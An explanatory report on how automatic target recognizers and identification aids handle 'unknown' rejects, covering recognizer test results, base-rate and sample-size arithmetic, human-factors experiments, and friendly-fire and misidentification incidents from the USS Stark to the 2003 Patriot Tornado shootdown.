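The recognizer declined to name a type when the entropy of its probabilities was above a threshold learned from the training data. Entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one type, 1 if two types have 50 percent each, and about 3.3 if ten types are equally likely. Friend and Bauer (2010) later published an entropy method in a journal article, *An Entropy-based Scheme for Automatic Target Recognition*.

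Friend also tried the Kullback-Leibler distance, which compares the recognizer's probabilities with a perfectly certain answer. In Turnbaugh's account, this distance reduces to the negative logarithm of the best candidate's probability. A threshold on it therefore works like Chow's, except that each type has its own threshold.

Turnbaugh preferred a rule that compares the gap between the two best scores with the full range of scores. In one example, the best two scores are 0.48 and 0.42 and the lowest is 0.01, so the gap is 0.06 and the range is 0.47. If the rule requires a gap of at least 10 percent of the range, or 0.047, the recognizer names the top-scoring type. If it requires 20 percent, or 0.094, the recognizer gives no identification. The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when probabilities are unreliable, but it can miss new types.

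When a target appears to be outside the library and also resembles two known types, Turnbaugh's system reports only "out of library", so a crew would not learn which two types it resembled.

### More looks, worse novelty rejects

Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, repeated Friend's test with slightly different processing. The replication is especially useful because the institute's website lists *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar*, apparently Friend's dissertation, as withdrawn. Leap's results for the two radar polarizations were:

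| Looks at each target | Accuracy on familiar types | Accuracy at telling familiar from unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–96% | 70% |
| 2 | 94–95% | 70–72% |
| 5 | 96–97% | 68–72% |
| 10 | 98% | 59–62% |

Taking ten looks at each target improved the recognizer's naming but made its novelty rejects less reliable. Friend had recorded only the share of unfamiliar targets caught, which rose with more looks. Leap found that this gain came with more frequent rejection of familiar targets.

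Turnbaugh explains that a vehicle's profile changes a lot with the viewing angle, and the method averages the distances from all the looks. A few poor matches can push a familiar vehicle's average over its threshold, while the average for an incorrect type stays under that type's threshold. A crew therefore can't assume that more looks make a novelty reject more reliable. Designers could instead use repeated looks in a sequential test, such as the one in *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition* (Koch, Haschke and Malone, 2004), which minimizes the expected number of observations needed for a decision.

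The test had ten familiar types and five unfamiliar ones, with the same number of profiles for each. If the 70 percent is the share of all profiles sorted correctly, even that is only slightly better than the 67 percent a detector would score by never rejecting anything. At ten looks, Friend's method scored below 67 percent.

Very different detectors can also get the same score. One that catches 10 percent of unfamiliar targets and never rejects a familiar one would score 70 percent, though it would rarely warn a crew about a new type. One that catches 90 percent of unfamiliar targets but rejects 40 percent of familiar ones would also score 70 percent, and it would issue so many false warnings that crews might start ignoring them. Turnbaugh defines the figure as the share of unfamiliar targets caught, which doesn't fit Leap's explanation of why it fell.

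Leap also tried to build a better detector by marking the regions of the data where no familiar vehicle appeared and training a neural network to treat those regions as unfamiliar. This worked on artificial data, but on the radar data it was right only about half the time, even at one of the easiest viewing angles. The unfamiliar vehicles fell in the same regions as the familiar ones because the ten measurements that the students took from each profile did not separate them. No threshold on distance can solve that problem, so the recognizer would need different measurements or another sensor.

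Turnbaugh then trained a separate detector for each library type, with the other nine types standing in for unfamiliar vehicles. One version, based on a neural network called a self-organizing map, was right 70 percent of the time. For this test, Turnbaugh assumed that the recognizer had already chosen the correct library type. That assumption is generous because the recognizer had made many mistakes without a reject option.

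### One pair of rates applied to 1,000 tracks

Reporting two rates, the share of unfamiliar targets caught and the share of familiar targets wrongly rejected, avoids the ambiguity of a single accuracy figure. Li and colleagues measured both rates in 2025 tests, but on photographs rather than radar data. Their recognizers wrongly rejected 5 percent of familiar images and caught, on average, fewer than 40 percent of unfamiliar ones.

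The table below applies these rates to 1,000 tracks, using 40 percent for the share caught, which is slightly generous:

| Unfamiliar tracks | Familiar tracks rejected | Unfamiliar tracks rejected | Unfamiliar tracks given a familiar name | Share of rejects that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 7% |
| 100 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 47% |
| 500 | 25 | 200 | 300 | 89% |

In peacetime, when nearly all traffic consists of known types, most novelty rejects would be false alarms. If an enemy launched hundreds of a new drone, most rejects would be correct, but the recognizer would still give 300 of the drones the wrong name. The recognizer is the same in every row, so to judge what a reject means, a crew needs an estimate of how common unfamiliar types are as well as the test results.

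For the same reason, lowering the false rejection rate can help a crew more than designers might expect. If the recognizer in the first row wrongly rejected 1 percent of familiar tracks instead of 5 percent, and still caught four of the ten unfamiliar ones, it would produce about 14 rejects instead of 54, and a crew might have time to investigate them all.

### What the tests leave out

The students labeled vehicles as friendly or hostile by type, counting the ZIL-131, a Soviet-designed truck, as friendly and the T-72 as hostile. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the recognizer could tell a friendly T-72 from a hostile one.

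Turnbaugh's test also used an artificial mix of targets, with equal numbers of hostile and friendly profiles. About 90 percent of the hostile labels were correct. If only one vehicle in ten were hostile, the same error rates would give about 92 correct hostile labels and 97 wrong ones per 1,000 vehicles, so fewer than half would be correct. An older radar recognizer had the same problem. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, it could not calculate confidence correctly without the ratio of targets to similar-looking objects.

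The tests also evaluate only the recognizer's output. They don't count a rejected friend as a critical error, although under weapons free the reject could expose the friend to attack. To measure that risk, testers would have to include the weapons control status and the other sources of identification.

No operators took part either, so the tests can't show whether operators would investigate a reject, ignore it or treat it as a sign of hostility. A panel of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board concluded in its report *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty 2005) that recognizers could help pilots and image analysts but not replace their judgment.

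The students had good images and assumed they knew roughly which way each vehicle was facing. Turnbaugh assumed this to within 7 degrees, while earlier students had allowed 22.5 degrees. The tests therefore provide little evidence about rejects caused by poor input.

### How many trials a rare error needs

A recognizer that never calls a friendly aircraft hostile in testing can still pose a serious risk of fratricide. After *n* independent trials without this error, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

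| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Turnbaugh's test set contained 241 original images of each friendly type, or 1,205 in all. Even if the recognizer had made no critical errors on these images, its true critical error rate could have been as high as 1 in 400. At that rate, it would label 25 of every 10,000 friendly tracks hostile.

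The testers also have to count rejects. A recognizer that rejects every friendly aircraft will never label one hostile, so it can pass 30,000 trials and still be useless. Testers who claim a low error rate therefore also need to report the share of targets that the recognizer named.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. Turnbaugh's software expanded each set of 241 images to 360 by filling in the angles between them, but the added images contain no new information. Turnbaugh also split the images between training and testing at random, so the recognizer had often trained on the same vehicle from almost the same angle as in the test image. Shaya found that recognizers do badly when the library lacks the test angle, which suggests that the random split made the test much easier.

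The problem is worse if all the images of a type show a single vehicle. A recognizer might handle that vehicle well from every angle but fail on another of the same type that is damaged or carries extra equipment. The friendly half of the data would then provide only five trials of how the recognizer handles new vehicles. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by exact calculation, five successes can't rule out an error rate of 45 percent.

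Testers are unlikely to fly 30,000 friendly aircraft past a radar to test a recognizer, because simulation is much cheaper. Some research on reject options has relied entirely on simulation. For example, in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, Mindrup (2005) added a non-declaration option to combined recognizers using only generated data.

Simulated results can be too optimistic. Thompson (2006), in *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System*, compared a simulation with real radar images and a recognizer already in use on surveillance aircraft. The software combined several looks at each target, and the test included vehicles outside the library. The simulation overestimated performance by nearly 10 percent. A simulation with that much error might be adequate for estimating how many tanks a recognizer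 will name, but it cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

If a friendly aircraft is in danger only when its transponder fails and the recognizer calls it hostile, testers can also test for the two failures separately. About 300 trials of each, with no failures, would suggest that both happen together less than once in 10,000 flights, but only if the two are independent. A missile hit that destroys a friendly fighter's transponder might also bend its wing and change its radar profile, so testers would need to run the recognizer on damaged aircraft as well as intact ones.

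## Experiments with people using aids that answer "unknown"

Tests on stored radar data can measure how often a recognizer rejects a target, but not how a person will respond. Several experiments have studied this response with infantry tasks, in which one person must decide within seconds whether the figure ahead is an enemy.

Armies have built identification aids for ground forces that work much like aircraft IFF. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes one for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. When a gunner uses the laser rangefinder, the system sends an encrypted query to the target. If a friendly vehicle answers, a light comes on in the gunner's sight. If nothing answers, the gunner hears a voice message that the target is unknown. The exchange takes less than a second.

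### Telling people what "unknown" is worth

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a simulated rifle aid that could answer only "friend" or "unknown". It answered "unknown" for enemies and also for friends with broken transponders, so that answer was evidence of an enemy but not proof. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, sometimes with the aid and sometimes without it. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

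The right response depends on what share of the targets marked "unknown" are enemies. Suppose 80 percent are, and a participant considers shooting a friend and missing an enemy equally bad. The participant should then shoot unless the target's appearance favors a friend by more than four to one. If half are enemies, the "unknown" answer adds nothing, and the participant should go by appearance alone. Participants will shoot friends if they rely too heavily on "unknown" and miss enemies if they ignore it.

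Wang and colleagues therefore measured reliance by how much the aid changed a participant's general readiness to shoot, which psychologists call response bias. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

Participants' trust in the aid correlated with both how reliable they believed it was and how much they relied on it, but those two did not correlate with each other. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, telling soldiers how reliable an aid is may not be enough to make them act on that information.

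### Why the figure goes out of date

Just as the meaning of IFF silence depends on which aircraft are in the area, a reliability figure for "unknown" is correct only for a particular mix of targets. If *e* is the share of targets that are enemies and *f* is the share of friends that the aid fails to recognize, Bayes' rule gives

share of unknowns that are enemies = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

In Bryant and Smith's experiments, one friend and one enemy walked along each path through the simulated terrain at different times, so half of the targets were enemies. The table compares that mix with one in which enemies are rarer. Each column is for 200 targets and an aid that fails to recognize a quarter of the friends.

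| | Half are enemies | One in ten is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies marked "unknown" | 100 | 20 |
| Friends marked "unknown" | 25 | 45 |
| Share of unknowns that are enemies | 80% | 31% |

The aid works equally well in both columns, but the right response to its answer differs. In the first, the participant should shoot unless the target looks much more like a friend. In the second, the participant should shoot only if the target's appearance favors an enemy by more than nine to four. A soldier who trained on the first mix then served in the second would shoot far too readily, even after memorizing the correct figure for the training exercise.

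Civilians make the difference larger because they carry no transponders. If 100 of the 180 friends in the second column were civilians instead, only 14 percent of the unknowns would be enemies.

One remedy is to show a current estimate on the aid itself, so that users don't have to remember a figure from a briefing. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways of building reliability information into the display. The estimate would still need a realistic value for *e*. A rifle sight cannot measure how many enemies are in the area, so someone has to supply that number and revise it when the situation changes. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue more generally that people have to recalibrate their reliance on AI advice when its performance fluctuates or it conflicts with other sources.

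### A dark light and a missing dot

Bryant and Smith used a modified video game to compare two kinds of aid. Their 24 participants were employees of a Canadian defense laboratory, students working there and people from local universities. Each played a soldier at a checkpoint and used a mouse to aim and fire at figures that appeared one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, uniforms, how they walked and whether they were aiming a rifle.

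In one condition, participants could query a target, and a blue light on the rifle came on if the target was a friend. In another, they could call up a handheld map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without one, and the two aids worked about equally well.

However, the rifle light was much better than any real aid. No friend's transponder ever failed and the targets included no civilians, so whenever the light stayed dark, the target was an enemy. Bryant and Smith point out that a missing reply is ambiguous in the field. Their result shows how much such an aid can help when a missing reply always means an enemy.

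A second experiment came closer to the problem of an ambiguous "unknown". Another 24 people used the map, and the researchers discarded the data of one who performed poorly. In two of the four blocks of trials, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions. A friend walking at 1.5 meters per second would be 15 meters from the matching dot, so a participant who checked the map would find no friend marked where that person stood.

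Participants shot significantly more friends when the map lagged, but they still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, about as many as before. Warning them of the delay made no measurable difference, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that people do better when they know an aid's reliability.

Two things weaken the contradiction. Knowing that a dot is ten seconds old is less useful than knowing how often "unknown" means an enemy, because the participant still has to estimate where the friend has gone. Also, every participant completed the block without the warning first, so some may already have noticed the lag and learned nothing new from the warning.

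Bryant and Smith concluded that the delay made people readier to shoot without significantly reducing their ability to tell friends from enemies. They measured the two separately, using formulas from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

readiness to shoot = ½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate))

Here a hit is shooting an enemy, a false alarm is shooting a friend, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. The second formula follows their description of the results rather than the version they printed, which has a minus sign in front that would reverse its meaning.

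A participant who shoots 95 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends has a sensitivity of 2.9 and a readiness to shoot of 0.2. If the participant then shoots 25 percent of friends but still shoots 95 percent of enemies, sensitivity falls to 2.3 and readiness rises to 0.5. By these formulas, a rise in false alarms with no change in hits always lowers sensitivity and raises readiness to shoot. The lack of a significant drop in sensitivity may therefore only reflect noisy data from 23 people.

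Readiness to shoot is also the hardest measure to carry over to real operations. In earlier pilot studies, participants had worried so much about shooting friends that the researchers considered them overly cautious. For these experiments, the researchers told participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage and that only the checkpoint could stop them. A different story might have produced different behavior. Even within these experiments, the up-to-date map made people inclined to shoot in the first but not in the second.

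The greater danger to friends also appeared in a live-fire experiment. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003) tested 12 military police soldiers wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. Their identification aid was right either all the time or 60 percent of the time. Its reliability affected how many friendly targets they shot, but not how many threats they missed. Twelve soldiers are too few to rule out an effect on missed threats, but the pattern matches the one with the lagging map.

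An aid that can confirm only friends would tend to produce this pattern. When it fails, friends who might otherwise look suspicious lose its protection, but enemies get the same answer they would get if it were working.

### Showing how sure the aid is

Instead of answering "unknown", an aid can give its best guess with a confidence level. In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), 41 participants did a target detection task with advice from an imperfect aid. They were more willing to follow the advice when the researchers presented the aid as an expert and it displayed high confidence. Relying on displayed confidence helps only if the confidence is justified, and recognizers can report very high confidence for targets they were not trained on.

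Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested a more elaborate display on 36 active-duty soldiers and analyzed the data of 29. In virtual reality, a figure in friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two walked toward the soldier from 50 or 75 meters away. A box always surrounded the figure. Two of the three conditions added a simulated AI system's estimate of the threat, shown either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. An estimate of 75 percent filled three quarters of the bar or eight of the dots.

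The researchers expected the estimates to make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence that they did. What changed was the kind of error. Without an estimate, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy. For distant figures, that caution disappeared when they could see the estimate:

| Display, for distant figures in unblended camouflage | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
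|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, about one in five of the figures that soldiers called enemies were friends. The share was about one in three with the dots and about two in five with the bar. These estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 6 to 34 percent for the box alone and 20 to 47 percent for the dots. The range printed for the bar must be a misprint, because it doesn't contain the estimate.

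Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the AI when a target is hard to see. They had programmed the AI's estimates to become more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached. Soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so for distant figures they relied on the estimate when it was least accurate and most uncertain. Trusting an AI more at long range may be reasonable if it identifies distant targets better than the soldier does, but this one initially did not.

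The result qualifies the earlier finding about disclosing reliability. Wang and colleagues told participants how reliable an answer was over many trials. Gardony and colleagues' soldiers had to interpret an estimate that could change ten times a second, in a game that awarded points for good performance. They may not have had time to consider that a bar filled to 60 percent meant the estimate was close to a guess. An aid that withheld its estimate until the figure was closer might have preserved their caution, but the experiment did not include one.

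Commanders looking at a map have more time to read such information, but the way it is displayed can still matter. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) simulated a battle on a tactical map that showed targets identified by AI. One version printed the probabilities in a label beside each target. Another showed a dot for each target and displayed the details only when the user moved the cursor over it. Users understood the situation best with the labels, which ensured they read the probabilities. The sample was small, and understanding the map better does not necessarily lead to better decisions about whom to attack.

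Designers also have to decide whether to mark doubtful targets at all. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) found that an aid which marked vehicles wrongly hurt users' performance more than one which left some vehicles unmarked. This favors withholding a doubtful name. But leaving a vehicle unmarked is different from marking it "unknown", because a user may take the missing mark to mean there is nothing to worry about.

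### How naval crews judge a track

Unlike a soldier with a rifle, a warship's crew sees a symbol instead of a person, shares the work, and can often query the track again or ask for a fighter to inspect it. Participants in the infantry experiments could do little except choose whether to shoot, so their error rates cannot predict how often a ship would fire on an unknown track.

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarize studies of US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defense roles on Aegis ships. Participants judged how threatening various aircraft were. The researchers found 18 kinds of evidence that they might use, though most people used between 6 and 13. The six most important were, in order:

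1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to a civilian air route
6. its radar emissions

Participants first formed an idea of what the aircraft was, such as an airliner or a military jet. That idea determined which evidence they examined and what they expected to find. They gave a lower threat rating to an aircraft that behaved as expected. If one of the top six items didn't fit, they were likely to change the rating, even when the overall pattern had changed little.

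Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that any participant changed an identification from one type of aircraft to another because of conflicting evidence. In about 36 percent of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit what they already believed. For example, someone who believes that a track is an airliner might attribute an odd altitude to faulty equipment.

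The timing of a reject therefore matters. An "unknown" that arrives before the crew has formed an idea of what the aircraft is may encourage them to keep looking. If it arrives later, they could explain it to fit what they already suspect, as an enemy hiding its signature or as an airliner seen from a poor angle. The studies did not test recognizer rejects, so this is an inference from how people handled other evidence.

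Liebhaber and Feher proposed a display that lists the evidence for and against a threat, with the raw data and a bar showing how much each item matters. The officers they consulted wanted the overall rating in words, "high", "medium" or "low", because a number would look more precise than it was. Their concern is sensible, but a preference doesn't measure performance. A one-word rating also doesn't show a crew whether "medium" is based on solid evidence or almost none.

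### Evidence that points nowhere

In the earlier example of combining evidence, a poor-input reject left the probabilities unchanged because the recognizer was equally likely to reject every kind of aircraft. People do not seem to treat such evidence as neutral. In *Aggregating conclusive and inconclusive information*, Baranski and Petrusic (2010) had civilians and Canadian Navy officers judge 36 targets in a naval simulation. For each target, participants checked ten items, such as speed and direction, each of which was hostile, peaceful or inconclusive.

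The researchers compared three models of how people might use the inconclusive items. Take a target with six peaceful items, two hostile ones and two inconclusive ones:

- If people ignore the inconclusive items, the target is 6/8, or 75 percent, peaceful.
- If they split them evenly between the two sides, it is 7/10, or 70 percent, peaceful.
- If they count them only in the total, it is 6/10, or 60 percent, peaceful.

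The second model fitted the civilians best. Their judgments were even less extreme than it predicted, so inconclusive items made peaceful targets look less peaceful and hostile targets look less hostile. The second model fitted half of the officers, and the third fitted the other half. The officers did not show the civilians' additional shift toward the middle. Neither group was best described as ignoring the inconclusive items.

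Each time a recognizer rejected an input as too poor to classify, a crew that reasoned this way would become somewhat more suspicious of a probable airliner or somewhat less wary of a probable attacker. Designers could avoid this by leaving poor-input rejects off the list of evidence. But the crew would then need some other sign that the recognizer had failed to identify the aircraft, or they might not know to look again from a better angle.

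## Accident investigations from 1987 to 2003

Accident investigators usually study only decisions that ended badly, whereas experimenters can count every decision their participants make. But investigators can sometimes reconstruct, minute by minute, how a crew labeled a real track. The American cases from 1987 to 2003 include a frigate whose crew did not stop an attacker, a cruiser whose crew shot down an airliner, and three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missile batteries.

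### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi pilots regularly flew over the gulf to attack Iranian shipping. The United States was not at war with either country.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation. The US Navy (2018) released his report with the opinions blacked out, but the findings of fact are mostly readable. The U.S. Naval Institute considers his investigation more authoritative than a parallel House committee inquiry, which interviewed only enlisted sailors.

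An American radar plane picked up the Mirage first. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), its crew passed the aircraft on as unidentified, assumed friendly and assumed Iraqi, more than an hour before the attack. Sharp's findings supply the rest:

| Local time | Label or decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | "Air unknown" | The Stark's radar detects the aircraft, and an operator enters a new symbol |
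| 21:03 | No warning | The operator asks to send a standard radio warning at 43 nautical miles, and the tactical action officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:04 | Iraqi F-1 | The Stark reports its evaluation to the regional commander |
| 21:05 | No change | The aircraft turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | Possible threat | The tactical action officer sees the turn and orders warnings; the pilot fires the first missile at about the same time |
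| 21:09 | | The first missile hits |

The crew therefore knew the aircraft's type and nationality at least three minutes before the launch. Another American ship, USS Coontz, had been reporting that the aircraft was flying a "ship attack profile". The Stark's crew misjudged its intent. They expected it to fly past and were preparing to collect data for a routine report on the encounter. A recognizer that named the Mirage would only have confirmed the identification they already had.

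The rules of engagement allowed the crew to act. Crews had to ask potentially hostile aircraft for their identity and intentions, repeat the request if they got no satisfactory answer, and then take stronger steps. The rules also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The refused warning would have gone out before the Mirage came within the Exocet's nominal range of 38 nautical miles. The crew never fired a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship before it took the first hit.

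The Iraqi pilot also made an identification error. The Los Angeles Times reports that he felt sure the target was inside an exclusion zone that Iran had declared, where Iraq considered every ship hostile. According to American tracking data, the Stark was 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. The Iraqi practice resembled weapons free in that pilots relied on a ship's position instead of identifying it, so a mistake about position was enough to make a neutral ship a target.

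### What changed in the rules

USS Vincennes reached the Gulf a year later, in May 1988. Her captain had revised rules, which the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes only in part. In an attached endorsement, Admiral Crowe wrote that the revision clarified commanders' authority to protect their ships once an aircraft showed hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

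The new rules may have changed the emphasis more than the substance, because the old rules also told captains not to absorb a first attack. Censors deleted nearly all of the 1988 text, so outsiders can't compare the two sets word for word. But the Navy had allowed the Stark's captain and another officer to resign without courts-martial, which gave captains another reason to read the new rules as a push toward earlier action.

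In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves to American warships. The notice warned that aircraft that failed to answer, or flew in a threatening way, might be at risk, so a warship's crew could now count radio silence against an aircraft.

That reasoning had worked once, on 18 April 1988. During a day of fighting with Iranian ships, the crew of USS Wainwright fired on an aircraft that had ignored repeated warnings and kept closing, and the aircraft was in fact an Iranian F-4 fighter.

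### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both airliners and Iranian military aircraft used the airport. The flight climbed normally along its assigned air route, toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

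Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes as well as the crew's testimony. The label changed as follows, in Greenwich time:

| Time | Label or report | Who and why |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | "Unknown-assumed enemy" | A tracking operator labels the aircraft as it leaves the Iranian coast |
| 06:50 | F-14 | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code, and another operator tags the track on the large display |
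| 06:51 | "Possible" airliner | An officer sees the aircraft slowly climbing and calls this out; the captain raises a hand in acknowledgment, but the F-14 tag stays |
| 06:53 | F-14, descending | An operator reports falling altitude; the tapes show a steady climb |
| 06:54 | Target | Captain Will Rogers turns the firing key |

The operator applied the first label within a minute of detection, before anyone had challenged the aircraft by radio. Censors removed the name of the instruction that the operator was following. The timing suggests that the label came from a rule about aircraft leaving the Iranian coast, rather than a judgment about this particular aircraft.

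The second label came from an error in matching a signal to a track. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol while it was near Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment accepted transponder replies stayed over the airport. Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, in weather that carried radio signals unusually far. Throughout the flight, the ship's main computer received only the airliner's civilian code, 6760.

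The ship had no recognizer that could have contradicted the F-14 report. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew looked for radar signals typical of an F-14 and found none. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles and held off partly for that reason, but an F-14 can fly with its radar switched off. The ship's receivers had not picked up the Airbus's weather radar either, so the lack of signals did little to show whether the aircraft was an F-14 or an airliner.

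The false reports of descent are harder to explain. Fogarty thought the operator might have misread the display or given ranges that others took for altitudes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead describes a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American Navy jet that now had the old number. The Department of Defense report partly supports this account. It says that at 06:52 an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. But Fogarty ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link, and did not attribute the reports of descent to the reused number.

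### Did the F-14 label matter?

Crowe doubted that identifying the aircraft as the wrong type made much difference, because the track would otherwise have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, the original label was nearly as dangerous as the misidentification.

Crowe probably underestimated the effect of the F-14 label. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty thought some of the crew, convinced they were tracking an F-14, might have unconsciously distorted later data to fit that belief. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If the F-14 label made that report more likely, the crew might not have made the report without the label.

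The crew of USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship and gave off no F-14 radar signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information. His judgment suggests that the evidence could be read another way, though the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was flying toward the Vincennes, which was in a gun battle.

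The crew's experience may have led them to underestimate the chance that an aircraft was civilian. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the force challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Because crews chose which aircraft to challenge, the traffic at Bandar Abbas was a better guide to what an aircraft leaving that airport was likely to be. The Department of Defense report lists eight F-14 patrol entries for the eight days before the shootdown, and ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July alone.

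Crowe treated the aircraft's takeoff 27 minutes after any scheduled departure as grounds for suspicion. But Flight 655 was the only airline flight due to leave that morning, and it had not yet left. A half-hour delay is not unusual for an airliner. The fighting made a military flight more likely than on an ordinary day, so the schedule could not establish what the aircraft was, but it was a reason to take seriously the officer's description of it as a "possible" airliner.

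The airliner's radio silence was also weak evidence. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the international frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The Stark's crew initially treated the unidentified Iraqi attacker as "assumed friendly," while the Vincennes' crew initially treated the unidentified Iranian airliner as "assumed enemy." Both assumptions were reasonable given recent politics, but both were wrong about these aircraft. Two cases can't establish that the revised rules caused the second error, though Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons for Rogers' decision to fire.

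### The Black Hawks

Fogarty wrote that visual identification was the only positive way to tell friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones. Visual identification failed six years later, on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

The pilots had queried the helicopters by IFF but did not get the replies they needed, partly because the Black Hawks were using the wrong code for that area. Without those replies the helicopters remained unidentified, so the pilots flew past to identify them by sight. They mistook the Black Hawks, which carried external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Mi-24 Hinds, and this mistake gave them grounds to fire. The crew of a radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the pilots that the targets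 were friendly.

The pilots sought better evidence about the unknown track, as a crew should. They then misidentified the aircraft's type when they could have said they were not sure. A fighter pilot sent to inspect an unknown aircraft therefore needs a reject option, just as a recognizer does.

### Patriot's two permitted targets

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were errors of another kind, in which software helped assign the label. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report.

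Patriot can shoot at aircraft, but in this campaign it had no assigned air defense role. Its job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot was not meant to engage aircraft of unknown identity, so an aircraft could become a target only if it was classified as one of these two types of missile.

Patriot did well in its assigned role. The coalition deployed up to 62 fire units, 40 of them American. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

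### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado (tail number ZG710) returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Some accounts date the loss to 23 March, probably because it was after midnight in Kuwait.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, summarizes the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot battery detected the Tornado as it returned to Kuwaiti airspace. When the aircraft began its descent, the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defense.

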